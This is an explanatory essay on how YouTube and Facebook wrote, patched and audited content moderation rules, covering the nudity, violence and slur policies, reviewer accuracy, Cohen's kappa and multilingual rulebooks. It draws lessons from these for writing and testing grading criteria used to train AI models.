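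The guide also has to state what authority its examples have. Chen and Zhang's results suggest making them binding, at least where the developer trusts the recorded answers. The grader would first state which examples were decided for a reason that also applies to the new answer, and then follow them. If it departs from an example that looks similar, it should name the fact that makes the difference. When an example contradicts the wording of the criterion, the grader should report the conflict to the person responsible for the criterion instead of resolving it, because either the example or the wording could be wrong.

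The date tells that person which examples to recheck after a change. If version 5 of the criterion allows the addresses of registered businesses, the landlord example should be rechecked, since some landlords run their business from home. Someone should also confirm that old entries are still in the guide. Facebook misplaced a 2017 instruction on discussing the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, and agreed to restore it only after the Oversight Board recommended this in 2021.

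## Handling edge cases and controlling changes

In the summer of 2006, YouTube's reviewers worked from a folded sheet with room for only a few instructions: remove animal abuse, blood, visible nudity and pornography. Blood is easy to recognize, but a ban on it covers a nosebleed and a surgeon's lecture as well as a stabbing. That autumn, YouTube's lawyer and its heads of policy and support expanded the list into a six-page booklet, using data and sample videos from the reviewers, according to Type Investigations. The company annotated and reissued the booklet for years, and Klonick found that it drafted many of the new rules as exceptions to old ones.

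### Exceptions to YouTube's ban on violence

In late December 2006, two videos of Saddam Hussein appeared on YouTube shortly after his execution. One showed the hanging, and the other showed his corpse in the morgue. Both broke the guidelines, but Nicole Wong's team kept the hanging video because of its historical value and removed the morgue video as gratuitous violence.

The next year, YouTube removed a video of four men beating a man in a cell. Journalists and protesters explained that it came from Wael Abbas, an Egyptian human rights activist who wanted to expose police abuse. Wong told Klonick that the video had no title and that she "had no way of knowing what it was". YouTube restored it. "And then we had to create another exception to the no-violence rule," Wong said. In 2009, YouTube made a newsworthiness exemption for the video of Neda Agha-Soltan.

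Historical value, evidence of abuse and newsworthiness all depend on facts that a reviewer may not find in the video. Under its 2007 exception, YouTube could restore such a video once somebody had explained it, but a reviewer who found another untitled video of a beating would still not know its context.

Exceptions also create new disputes about where they apply. A former screener at a major video site told Type Investigations that he had to remove videos of drug-related violence from Mexico but leave up videos of political violence from Syria and Russia. This angered him because he thought people in all three places were dying in what were really civil wars.

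Facebook's manual for freelancers was no simpler. Klonick observes that its lists of banned content held as many exceptions as rules. Hate speech was allowed if it was humorous, for example, unless the post used a slur or the humour was "not evident". This exception had two exceptions of its own, and the second depended on the reviewer's taste.

### The nudity rule from 2007 to 2023

Facebook began with a simple position on nudity. Chris Kelly, its first general counsel, told Angwin and Grassegger that the company was "really aggressive about saying we are a no-nudity platform". He wanted to avoid the police attention that MySpace was getting. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and less than a year later it was removing photos of mothers breastfeeding.

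Gillespie follows the dispute in *Custodians of the Internet*. At first Facebook refused to make an exception. In 2009 it said it left most breastfeeding photos alone and removed those with a "fully exposed breast". A representative said the company was reviewing thousands of complaints a day and preferred to draw the line at nudity, whether a photo was obscene, artistic or natural. This is a good argument for a hard rule, since reviewers can spot a nipple more easily than they can judge artistic purpose. But campaigners pointed out that many of the removed photos showed no nipple, so reviewers were making mistakes even with this simple rule.

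| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Facebook states publicly where the line is | A protest at its offices, a Facebook group with over 80,000 members, and press coverage |
| June 2013 | Exception for photos taken after a mastectomy | Public pressure |
| May 2014 | The policy says that it allows active breastfeeding, paintings and sculptures | More protests, a petition and wider press criticism |
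| September 2016 | Facebook restores the napalm photograph and promises to rewrite its rules | Removals of posts by an author, a newspaper and Norway's prime minister |
| January 2023 | The Oversight Board recommends new criteria for the whole policy | Appeals by a couple over two Instagram posts |

Some campaigners thought the 2014 text changed only the emphasis, and removals continued after it. Gillespie suggests that Facebook could not get hundreds of reviewers to apply a new exception immediately and consistently.

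Facebook's reviewers were following their training when they removed the napalm photograph. Reuters later reported, as Gillespie recounts, that Facebook's trainers had used this picture as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent. The Associated Press had faced the same problem in 1972. One of its editors rejected the picture because of the girl's nudity, and the head of its photo department in Vietnam argued by telex with New York for an exception. They agreed to send it out without a close-up of the girl alone. The editors had to decide on only one photograph, whereas Facebook needed an instruction for thousands of reviewers. An exception for this picture alone would be easy to apply but would not cover a photograph from last week's war. An exception for "historic" pictures would cover more, but Justin Osofsky, a Facebook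 vice president, conceded that there was often "no clear line" between images with historic significance and images without it.

### Who gets an exception

Klonick says the press seldom changes a platform's policy by itself, but can when users organise or a public figure is involved. As far as she knew, none of the earlier removals of the napalm photograph had affected a famous author, a political leader or a newspaper editor, and Facebook had not reversed any of those removals.

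Thousands of removals of the napalm photograph had not alerted Facebook to a mistake, because the reviewers were giving the answer Facebook expected. When its new team in India began removing photos of open-mouthed kissing, Facebook noticed within a day or two, since those removals differed from the expected answers and counted as errors. A company that checks decisions only against its own rulebook will count removals like those of the napalm photograph as correct, however many there are.

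If complaints are the main way to discover a bad rule, exceptions will favor the people who are best at complaining. The leaders of the breastfeeding campaign included experienced activists, and several were health or education professionals. A new mother who quietly accepted the removal of her photo did nothing to change the policy. Neither did users who had reported such photos because they disliked seeing them. Gillespie notes that the campaigners' victory overrode those users' values.

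The public record probably exaggerates this effect, because exceptions that began with a reviewer's question rarely make the news. Klonick reports that much of the change in the rules came from moderation itself. Peter Stern, who led Facebook's policy risk team, told her that the company was trying to look beyond the individual incidents that drew criticism.

### When exceptions and rules interact

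By 2023, Meta allowed uncovered female nipples in photos of breastfeeding, childbirth and the moments after it, protest, and medical situations such as breast cancer awareness or gender confirmation surgery. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) counted at least 18 more internal factors about nipples and these exceptions. In some cases reviewers had to assess the type and amount of visible scarring.

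The decision concerned a transgender and non-binary couple who posted two photos of themselves bare-chested, with their nipples covered, to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. Human reviewers cleared each post more than once before another reviewer removed it under the rule on sexual solicitation. Both photos complied with the separate nudity rule, and Meta said they would have complied even with the nipples showing, because of the surgery.

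That rule required an offer and something sexually suggestive. Meta's Known Questions defined an offer so broadly that a link to a fundraising page technically counted, and the reviewers seem to have treated the bare chests as the suggestive part. The exception for surgery did not apply, because it belonged to the nudity rule. Meta admitted that some reviewers applied the solicitation guidance in an "overly-technical" way, though it could not say why these reviewers made their decision.

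The Board called the nudity policy "unworkable in practice." It asked Meta to conduct a full study of the effects on human rights, then replace the policy's criteria with clear, objective ones that did not discriminate by sex or gender. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, Meta committed to the smaller step of "focused internal human rights due diligence" on the policy.

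Such collisions become more likely as exceptions accumulate. If n exceptions can each apply independently, there are 2^n combinations, so adding an eleventh exception doubles the number from 1,024 to 2,048. The 18 factors about nipples would give 262,144 combinations if they were all independent yes-or-no questions. The real number is smaller, since a photo of a marble statue is unlikely to also show childbirth. But even a writer who checks only pairs has more work with each new exception, because the eleventh adds ten pairs and the nineteenth adds eighteen.

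Facebook's rules on Nazis show how two sensible exceptions can combine badly. According to Angwin and Grassegger, one exception allowed hate symbols in "political messaging". Facebook illustrated it for reviewers with a doctored photo of Mark Zuckerberg wearing a swastika on his sleeve. The other exception allowed calls to send Nazis to a concentration camp. If a user doctored a photo of a local politician in the same way and captioned it "Nazis should be sent to a concentration camp", the first exception would cover the picture and the second would cover the caption, but the whole post would call for sending a particular politician to a camp.

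Reviewers also spend time considering every exception, even when it does not apply. A rare exception can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose one nude photo in 10,000 qualifies for a new exception, and reviewers wrongly apply it to one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million nude photos, they will rightly keep up at most 100 and wrongly keep up about 1,000. The exception is worthwhile only if deleting a photo like the one from Vietnam is worse than leaving up about ten ordinary nudes.

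Facebook sometimes removed a special rule instead of adding to it. It once banned praise for violent resistance to the occupation of an internationally recognised state because, Dave Willner told Angwin and Grassegger, it did not want to judge who counted as a freedom fighter. It later dropped the rule and revised its general definition of terrorism.

### How changes were approved and sent out

The 2012 manual had numbered versions, each starting with a list of changes. In version 6.1, some entries gave the new instruction, such as the one that allowed no news exception for graphic images. The list in version 6.2 only named seven topics, including "PKK versus Kurdistan flags" and "Depicting bodily fluids", so reviewers had to compare the two manuals to find out what had changed about bodily fluids.

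By 2018 the changes were harder to follow. The New York Times found guidance in dozens of presentations and spreadsheets, with titles such as "Western Balkans Hate Orgs and Figures". The material on hate speech alone ran to 200 pages. Moderators also received instructions by email. One, in June 2018, was to allow praise of the Taliban, normally forbidden, if the post mentioned the group's decision to enter a ceasefire. Another was to find and remove false rumours that an Israeli soldier had killed a Palestinian medic. Before Pakistan's elections that July, moderators received a 40-page document on the country's parties.

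Some files were out of date. The one on the Balkans, last updated in 2016, still described the Bosnian Serb war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although police had arrested him in 2011. A recent date on a document is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked its contents.

In Myanmar, Facebook's guidance for moderators contradicted its own ban. In the spring of 2018, Facebook banned support for Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group accused of inciting violence against Muslims. Months later, its guidance on hate speech in Myanmar still included an instruction not to remove posts supporting the group, and Facebook corrected this only after the newspaper asked about it. In its reply, Facebook (2018) denied that a paperwork error had let the group stay on the site. It said it had been removing such posts since April and that there was only "one outdated training deck in circulation". Both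 accounts may be accurate, but moderators said they used these presentations every day, so a single outdated one could keep many posts online.

Facebook approved changes to its rules at a policy meeting held every two weeks. The New York Times had described engineers and lawyers at the meeting. Facebook called it a global forum and said that human rights experts, academics, former police officers, and specialists in counter-terrorism and online safety also attended. Proposals came from trends reviewers had noticed, feedback from inside and outside the company, and sudden events. The company had begun publishing minutes the month before and planned to introduce a public log of changes to the Community Standards in early 2019.

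Facebook cited its regular meeting with experts as proof that its changes were not "ad hoc". The newspaper compared the process to repairing an aeroplane in flight, with employees making a small change, waiting to see what happened, and then making another. A regular meeting with experts is better than a manager's whim, but neither account mentions anyone testing a proposed wording on old posts.

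Jud Hoffman told Klonick that his team had to react quickly enough to deal with the immediate problem, but carefully enough to avoid "flip-flopping on that particular issue every week". Monika Bickert described a conflict between covering every situation and having policies that Facebook could enforce accurately and explain clearly.

### Changing a grading criterion

Suppose an AI developer starts with the criterion "the answer contains no swear words". Graders soon fail good answers that quote a novel, explain an insult, translate a film subtitle or write dialogue for a user's screenplay, so the developer adds an exception for each. All four exceptions are needed because the user asked for text in which the word belongs. The developer could therefore replace them with one condition: "any swear word is in text that the user asked the model to quote, explain, translate or write".

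Before adopting this version, the developer should run it on saved answers and compare the results with the marks on record.

| Saved answer | Mark on record | Four exceptions | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a novel on request | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writes a poem that the user wanted full of swearing | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Writes an abusive email to a colleague on request | Fail | Fail | Pass |
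| Swears while explaining a train timetable | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The rewritten criterion handles the poem correctly but also allows the abusive email. The developer could limit "write" to fiction and verse, or cover the email with a separate criterion on harassment. Either change is easier to make before a model has trained on the new marks.

This check takes little time. Even human reviewers, at ten seconds a post, could recheck 10,000 old posts in about 28 hours, so Facebook could have done it too. But the marks on record can also be wrong. If Facebook had tested an exception for the napalm photograph against its training examples, the result would have looked like an error, because those examples listed the picture for removal. Somebody has to look at each disagreement and decide whether the new rule or the old mark is right.

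That person should be the criterion's owner, one named individual who approves its wording and keeps a list of every place it appears, including training slides and the instructions given to model graders. When the wording changes, the owner replaces all the copies. The list would also help someone notice that an instruction had disappeared, as Facebook's guidance on Öcalan did. Urgent changes can go out by message, but they should expire after a week unless the owner has added them to the main text. An exception for a temporary event, such as a ceasefire, also needs an end date.

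The owner also keeps a log of the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and the saved answers whose marks changed. Each mark should carry the version number of the criterion. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate after an edit could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

The log should also record how the developer learned of the problem. A developer may hear about a bad answer because an executive saw it or a screenshot spread online, but miss a more common failure because the people it annoys never complain. Before adding an exception, the owner can ask people to read a random sample of answers without seeing the criterion and mark which ones seem wrong. This would show roughly how common the problem is, and might reveal failures that meet the criterion.

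A developer should try rewriting a rule when a new exception has the same reason as an old one, or when an exception needs its own exception, as the humour exception did in Facebook's 2012 manual. The developer can have one set of graders apply the patched version and another apply the rewrite to the same saved answers, then keep the version that produces fewer mistakes. Sometimes the patched version will do better because its exceptions have nothing in common.

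## Measuring whether reviewers apply the rules consistently

Facebook also tested consistency by giving the same posts to two moderators, who couldn't see each other's decisions, and comparing the results. This is simpler than testing which version of a rule causes fewer mistakes, because nobody has to say which decisions were correct. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," Dave Willner told Vice. He said that moderators who were told to use their own judgement often disagreed.

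### How the audits worked

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes audits at a moderation site in Phoenix, Arizona, run for Facebook by the outsourcing firm Cognizant. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random. A Cognizant quality assurance employee reviewed those posts again, and full-time Facebook staff rechecked some of that employee's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score depended on how often the auditors agreed with him. Deleting the right post but citing the wrong reason counted as an error.

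In the short term, the right answer was whatever the auditor said it was. Miguel called the score "fake" because it would count his decision as correct if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin.

In addition to the audits, Facebook gave the same post to several reviewers and escalated their disagreements. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* also describes a system that gives some posts a second review before the company acts on them.

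The Phoenix target was 95 percent, and a sample of 50 is too small to tell whether one person has reached it. Three errors in 50 give a score of 94 percent, just below the target. A reviewer who is right 97 percent of the time will make at least three errors in about one sample out of five, while one who is right 92 percent of the time will still pass in nearly one out of four. Combining several weeks of audits would give a fairer result if the rules stayed the same for that long.

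### What reviewers did to protect their scores

Moderators in Phoenix who fell below 95 percent risked losing their jobs, so they had good reason to appeal every error, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant made this harder by requiring a more experienced contractor to approve each appeal first. Moderators were not supposed to lobby QAs in person, but two former QAs told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, said that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up, and he began bringing a gun to work.

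Some moderators lost points because they followed outdated instructions. During breaking news, managers posted guidance on Facebook's internal network, which showed posts out of chronological order. After the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because they saw an outdated post at the top of their feed.

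Cognizant's managers also discouraged moderators from sending questions to Facebook, so staff at the site sometimes invented their own rules. Three former moderators said a team leader had allowed images of erotic choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. If the QAs used the same test, all the site's moderators could score well by applying a rule Facebook had never written.

The scores also changed how moderators read posts. Trainers told them to consider a post as a whole, but Marcus, a moderator, told Vice that the need to be marked correct led everyone to rely on "the most clearly defined lines". He said moderators faced consequences if they scored below 98 percent. Those who did well received more hate speech cases, which are harder, and Facebook scored these the same way as the rest. A good moderator's score could therefore fall because the work had become more difficult.

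### Error rates and disputed decisions

In 2018 Facebook was aiming for an error rate below 1 percent on more than ten million posts a week. One percent of ten million is 100,000 errors a week, or about 14,000 a day, which is fewer than the tens of thousands a day that Vice reported. The actual number was probably higher than 14,000, because contractors were falling short of less strict accuracy targets. In Phoenix, accuracy was about 92 percent in February 2019. At that rate, ten million posts a week would have produced about 114,000 errors a day, though some of these would have been correct deletions for which the reviewer gave the wrong reason.

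A second Cognizant site, in Tampa, Florida, regularly missed a 98 percent target, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. It is unclear why the Phoenix site's target was lower. Even a site that scored exactly 98 percent would have made at least twice as many errors as Facebook's overall goal allowed.

The totals are larger when software also makes decisions. The Oversight Board reported that Meta made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules around the time the Board began studying cross-check. At that volume, 99 percent accuracy would mean about a million mistakes a day.

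Percentages don't show what the mistakes look like. In 2017, ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from readers and asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions. Six other posts broke the rules, but reviewers had never judged them, because users had reported them incorrectly or the author had deleted them. Facebook said it didn't have enough information to respond about the last two. The table shows Facebook's responses to some of the posts and pages ProPublica described.

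| Post or page | Original outcome | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
| Picture saying that the only good Muslim is a dead one | Left up | Violation, removed |
| Black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head, with a caption mocking him | Left up | Defended: no specific attack on a protected group |
| Woman in a shopping cart, shown as merchandise | Left up | Defended: not enough context to show non-consensual sexual touching |
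| Bloodied woman in a shopping cart, captioned as a "defective sandwich-maker" | Removed after repeated reports | Rules ban mocking victims of serious injury |
| Page called "Jewish Ritual Murder" | Left up despite repeated complaints | Removed |
| Activist's repost of comments calling for rape, with a caption criticising them | Removed, and the activist banned for 30 days | Restored: the caption condemned sexual violence |

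Facebook admitted a mistake in 22 cases and defended its decision in 19. The mistakes make up 54 percent of those 41 cases, but this is not an estimate of Facebook's overall error rate, because readers sent in posts that they already thought reviewers had got wrong. The 19 defended decisions are better evidence about the rules. Better training might have prevented many of the 22 mistakes, but it would have made reviewers more likely to leave up the picture of the man with the bucket.

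Users also found that reporting a post again could change the decision. This helps when the first reviewer has missed a violation, but it puts acceptable posts at risk. If each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly removing a post, ten reviewers will remove it about 40 percent of the time, because one removal is enough. Facebook told ProPublica that it limited how many times it reviewed a single post.

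### Current figures

Meta published its first global figures on wrongful removals in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures cover decisions by software as well as by people, so they are not directly comparable with the Phoenix scores.

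Meta calls this measure precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides when they disagree. If each labeller is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final label is right about 97 percent of the time. The extra labellers help much less if they all misread the rule in the same way.

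A change in labellers' training can change Meta's figures even if users post the same things. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta measured more nudity and graphic violence on both platforms, and said this was largely because improved reviewer training and workflows had changed how people labelled the samples. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure how much violating content people see. If similar models also decide what to remove, the measurements and the removal decisions may agree because the models make the same mistake.

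Precision covers only the posts a platform removes, so a platform could raise it by deleting only the most obvious violations.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including appeals. For the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) reported reversing 4.1 percent of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Users complained about 2,253,559 removals of ordinary Facebook posts, and Meta restored 786,034 posts, or about 35 percent. Some of the restored posts came from complaints made in earlier periods, so the two counts don't cover exactly the same posts.

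A platform can have precision of about 90 percent, a reversal rate of 4 percent and an appeal success rate of 35 percent at the same time. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If users appeal 100 of the removals and win 35, precision is 91 percent, the platform has reversed 3.5 percent of its removals, and 35 percent of appeals have succeeded. At least 55 of the wrongly removed posts are still down.

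Reversals also vary by subject. Meta restored about 55 posts for every 100 complaints about removals for adult nudity, but only about 12 for every 100 about hateful conduct. The lower rate doesn't prove that its decisions on hateful conduct were better. A second reviewer can easily see that software has mistaken an elbow for a breast, but is likely to apply a disputed rule on hateful conduct the same way the first reviewer did. Complaints about posts that Meta had left up succeeded about 10 percent of the time.

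Meta reversed 5.9 percent of its automated decisions on ordinary Facebook posts in Slovenian and 24.7 percent in Maltese, the lowest and highest rates among 24 languages. All 24 rates were above the overall rate of 4.1 percent, probably because the overall rate also covers accounts and advertising.

Other platforms report higher accuracy. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". TikTok may have become less accurate, or the two figures may measure different things.

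Users can also ask a body independent of the company, such as Appeals Centre Europe, to decide a dispute. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People who go to this trouble probably have stronger cases than most.

The filings contain little about the accuracy of human reviewers. Maynard, who built a public dashboard of the reports, explains that the standard forms include accuracy in the section on automated moderation, while the section on human moderators covers how many there are. When the Oversight Board asked Meta how accurately it enforced its bans on praising and supporting dangerous groups, Meta gave only a partial answer.

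Comparisons between platforms need particular caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised filings from eight platforms, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave contradictory information in two parts of the EU's reporting system.

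### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

Reviewers may agree with each other, they may agree with the auditor, and the rule may produce the result its writers wanted, but none of these guarantees the others. The roughly 40 decisions on the Knin cartoon agreed with one another, but Meta eventually concluded that the cartoon broke its rules. If Miguel and a QA both allowed a heroin sale, they would agree with each other even though the rule forbids the sale. Facebook's training slide on white men and black children gave reviewers a consistent answer that many people found indefensible.

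An audit can also fail to distinguish a correct reading from a shared mistake. Miguel left up "Autistic people should be sterilized" because, as he understood the policy, autism was not a protected characteristic. Moderators would have removed a post saying the same about men. But Facebook's 2017 list protected people with a "serious disability or disease". The policy's writers may have meant to include autism, meant to exclude it, or never thought about it. If the QA read the list as Miguel did, the QA marked his decision correct in all three cases.

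To find out whether a rule does what its writers wanted, someone has to judge the results without relying on the rule's wording. Facebook did something like this in 2019 when it surveyed users, and their answers did not match what its software was mostly deleting.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Agreement between two reviewers is easy to overestimate when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 posts and each flags 50 as violations, but only 25 posts are flagged by both. They agree on 95% of the posts, mostly because neither flagged 925 of them, but only half of the posts each reviewer flagged were also flagged by the other.

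| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **A does not flag** | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 950 posts, or 95 percent, which would have met the Phoenix target. But they agree on only 25 of the 75 posts that at least one of them flagged. Most of their agreement comes from posts that neither flagged.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how often they would have agreed by chance. If each had flagged 50 posts at random, both would flag a given post 0.25 percent of the time (5 percent of 5 percent), and neither would flag it 90.25 percent of the time (95 percent of 95 percent). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

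kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers achieved a little less than half of the possible improvement over chance. A third reviewer who left up all 1,000 posts without reading them would also agree with A 95 percent of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If A and B had each flagged 500 posts, with 475 in common, they would still have agreed 95 percent of the time, but kappa would be 0.90. Comparing kappas from very different sets of posts is therefore risky. Kappa can't show whether either reviewer is right.

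### Finding the cause of a disagreement

After what it called "painful mistakes", Facebook held reviews to work out whether the policy was wrong, a reviewer had misapplied it, or the tools had failed. Disagreements between reviewers should be reviewed the same way. In January 2019 Facebook told moderators to consider a recent breakup when a user expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" on its own still broke the rules, but moderators now had to allow it if the user also mentioned having just split up with a boyfriend.

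Suppose two reviewers disagree about a post that mentions the breakup. One of them may have read too quickly and missed the mention of the boyfriend. A careless reviewer will usually disagree with colleagues about many rules, and may judge the same post differently a month later. Coaching or a slower pace could help. But the reviewer may not have received the update, in which case the company should fix how it sends out changes.

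If someone posts "My husband left me in March" and it is now June, careful reviewers may disagree because the rule doesn't specify how long a breakup counts as recent. Coaching won't fix that, so the rule's author needs to add a time limit or a worked example.

Other reviewers may understand the exception but apply it as narrowly as they can because they think a breakup is no excuse for hatred. Clearer wording won't settle this disagreement about values. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, explain the decision and accept that some reviewers will still dislike it.

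If a company treats every disagreement as a reviewer's error, it will keep coaching people about a rule that it should rewrite.

### What to measure before releasing a grading criterion

An AI developer can run these checks before it uses a criterion to train a model. Suppose the criterion is "the answer warns the user if its information may be out of date". Two people who didn't write it mark the same 200 saved answers without seeing each other's marks. Each person fails 20 answers, but only 8 of these are the same. They agree on 88 percent of the answers, and kappa is about 0.33.

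The developer should then read the 24 answers on which they disagreed and ask both graders for their reasons. It might find the following:

| Disagreements | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | One grader counts "as of 2024, the fee is £30" as a warning | Say in the criterion whether a date is enough |
| 6 | One grader missed a warning in the last line of a long answer | Coach the grader, or allow more time |
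| 4 | One grader thinks a warning about the height of a mountain is silly | The criterion's owner decides which facts need a warning |

The number of failures matters as much as the number of answers. If only 5 percent of answers fail, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten failures, which is too few to learn much from. The developer can add answers that seem likely to fail, but should report their results separately so that nobody mistakes their higher failure rate for the normal one.

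Each criterion also needs its own figures. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement, so a single overall figure would mostly describe spam. Similarly, good results on 50 easy formatting criteria could hide bad results on one about medical advice.

The developer should report wrong passes and wrong failures separately because they have different effects on training. A wrong pass rewards the model for giving a stale train fare without a warning, while a wrong failure teaches it to add unnecessary warnings. Before either can be counted, the criterion's owner has to decide the correct marks, preferably before seeing the graders' marks.

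If the graders are people, their pay should not depend on matching those marks. Graders who lose money for every mismatch will try to guess what the owner wants. If they can mark an answer "unclear" without losing money, they will help the developer find the problem with dates.

The developer should also keep a fixed set of answers and have graders regrade them whenever the graders' training changes or a new model takes over the grading. If the pass rate on those answers rises from 80 to 85 percent, the graders have become more lenient.

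## Writing for many languages and cultures

Facebook used one rulebook for the whole world, so it could compare a reviewer in Hyderabad with one in Dublin. Dave Willner's reason for having a single rulebook had more to do with users than with reviewers. He said there were no "places" in Facebook, only people of different nationalities who met in the same forums. His example was a Greek user who insults Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user who reports the insult. If Greece and Turkey had separate rules, Facebook would have to choose which to apply. Under the writer's rules, Turkish users would have to read insults that they could not answer in kind, while under the reader's rules, someone in Istanbul could report a conversation between two people in Athens and have it deleted.

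A platform can also hide a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. In November 2006 Thailand's government threatened to block YouTube unless its owner, Google, removed twenty videos, some of which only showed the king with feet pasted onto his head. Nicole Wong first thought this was a stupid cartoon. But insulting the king was punishable by up to fifteen years in prison, and when Wong visited Thailand, some people teared up talking about the videos. Google hid the videos inside Thailand, except for those that criticised the military. It made a similar arrangement with Turkey over videos about Atatürk, but the Turkish government later demanded their removal worldwide. Google refused, and Turkey blocked YouTube.

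Hiding content by country works better for separate videos than for conversations. If Facebook hid the Greek user's comment in Turkey, Turkish users would see other people's replies to a comment they couldn't see. Facebook still used the method to some extent, or at least prepared to. Its global 2012 manual had at least one rule specific to Turkey, which told reviewers to escalate every attack on Atatürk. The manual also had a category called "IP Blocks and International Compliance", which suggests that specialists could hide a post from internet addresses in one country.

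### Whose norms the rulebook carried

The main objection to a single rulebook is that it reflects the culture of the people who write it, and at Facebook those people were American. Facebook's list of protected characteristics resembled the one in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and its separate treatment of public figures resembled American libel law. Jud Hoffman said that his team tried not to adopt American free speech law wholesale and started from the company's mission instead. Willner conceded that the mission, to make the world more open and connected, was not culturally neutral either, since North Korea would not agree with it.

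The list of eight protected characteristics in the 2017 training documents left out caste. A reviewer who saw an attack on Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste order, had to treat caste as a kind of ethnicity or leave the post up. The writers probably listed the divisions they knew, so the gap could have arisen without any hostility to Dalits. Meta later added caste, and it appears in the policy that the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) quotes.

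Facebook's distinction between attacking a religion and attacking its followers also met resistance. In 2012 a video called *Innocence of Muslims*, which portrayed Muhammad as a womaniser and a bully, led to violent protests in several countries. Hoffman's team watched it, found no attack on Muslims as people, and left it up. YouTube also left it up but restricted access in Libya and Egypt. A viewer who takes an insult to the Prophet as an insult to every Muslim would not consider Facebook's distinction neutral. But removing the video everywhere would have imposed that viewer's judgment on everyone else, so a single rule could not have satisfied both sides.

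In some languages, the same word can mean a country or its people. In April 2021, two months after a military coup in Myanmar, Facebook removed a Burmese post that swore about "tayote", which can mean either China or the Chinese. Facebook read it as an attack on Chinese people. The Oversight Board concluded from the rest of the post that the writer was cursing the Chinese state, which the rules allowed. The Verge Today noted that the Board itself had no members from Myanmar, though it did have experts from Taiwan and Indonesia.

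### The Hyderabad case

Sasha Rosse, who trained Facebook's first team in Hyderabad with Willner, wanted instructions so clear that someone who had never left a village in the Amazon could learn the job. The rules on nudity came fairly close to that standard, but sexualised pictures were harder to write rules for, because a fully clothed person can still be in a very sexual position.

A training list from 2010 or 2011 led reviewers in India to remove pictures of open-mouthed kissing. It gave observable features that made a picture too sexual, and ended with an instruction to take down anything else that felt sexual or pornographic.

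That line defeated the purpose of the list, because it let reviewers remove pictures that had none of the listed features. Facebook counted the removals as errors because its rules allowed kissing, "even for same-sex individuals", but some users in India would probably have preferred the reviewers' decisions. The stronger objection to those decisions is that the team reviewed posts from all over the world, so its ideas about kissing also limited what people in Brazil could post.

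The first moderators in California had worked from almost the same instruction, and nobody reported a jump in errors there. Their instincts may have been no better, but they were close to those of the people who decided what counted as an error.

### Slur lists and their borders

Hoffman found hate speech harder to write rules for than nudity. A ban on every use of the N-word would have silenced many Black Americans who use it among themselves. Meta's solution is to apply the same ban on slurs everywhere, with the same exceptions, such as the one for reclaimed words, but to vary the list of slurs by "market". It defines a market as a combination of country and language or dialect. In the Oversight Board's *South Africa Slurs* (2022), for example, both words at issue were on the list for the Sub-Saharan market, and the Board agreed with the removal.

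A list gives reviewers something observable to look for, but somebody has to keep it up to date. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes the case of "tugeges", which comes from a Kikuyu term for someone who gapes in confusion. The word spread during Kenya's 2022 election as an insult to Kikuyu voters, and Meta listed it as a slur in January 2024. By early 2025, many Kenyans were using it for anyone who followed a politician blindly. When a Facebook user applied it to supporters of a former deputy president, Meta's software deleted the comment and penalised the account, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal.

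Meta dropped the word in July 2025, after the Oversight Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. Meta began its 2025 audit of its lists later that month.

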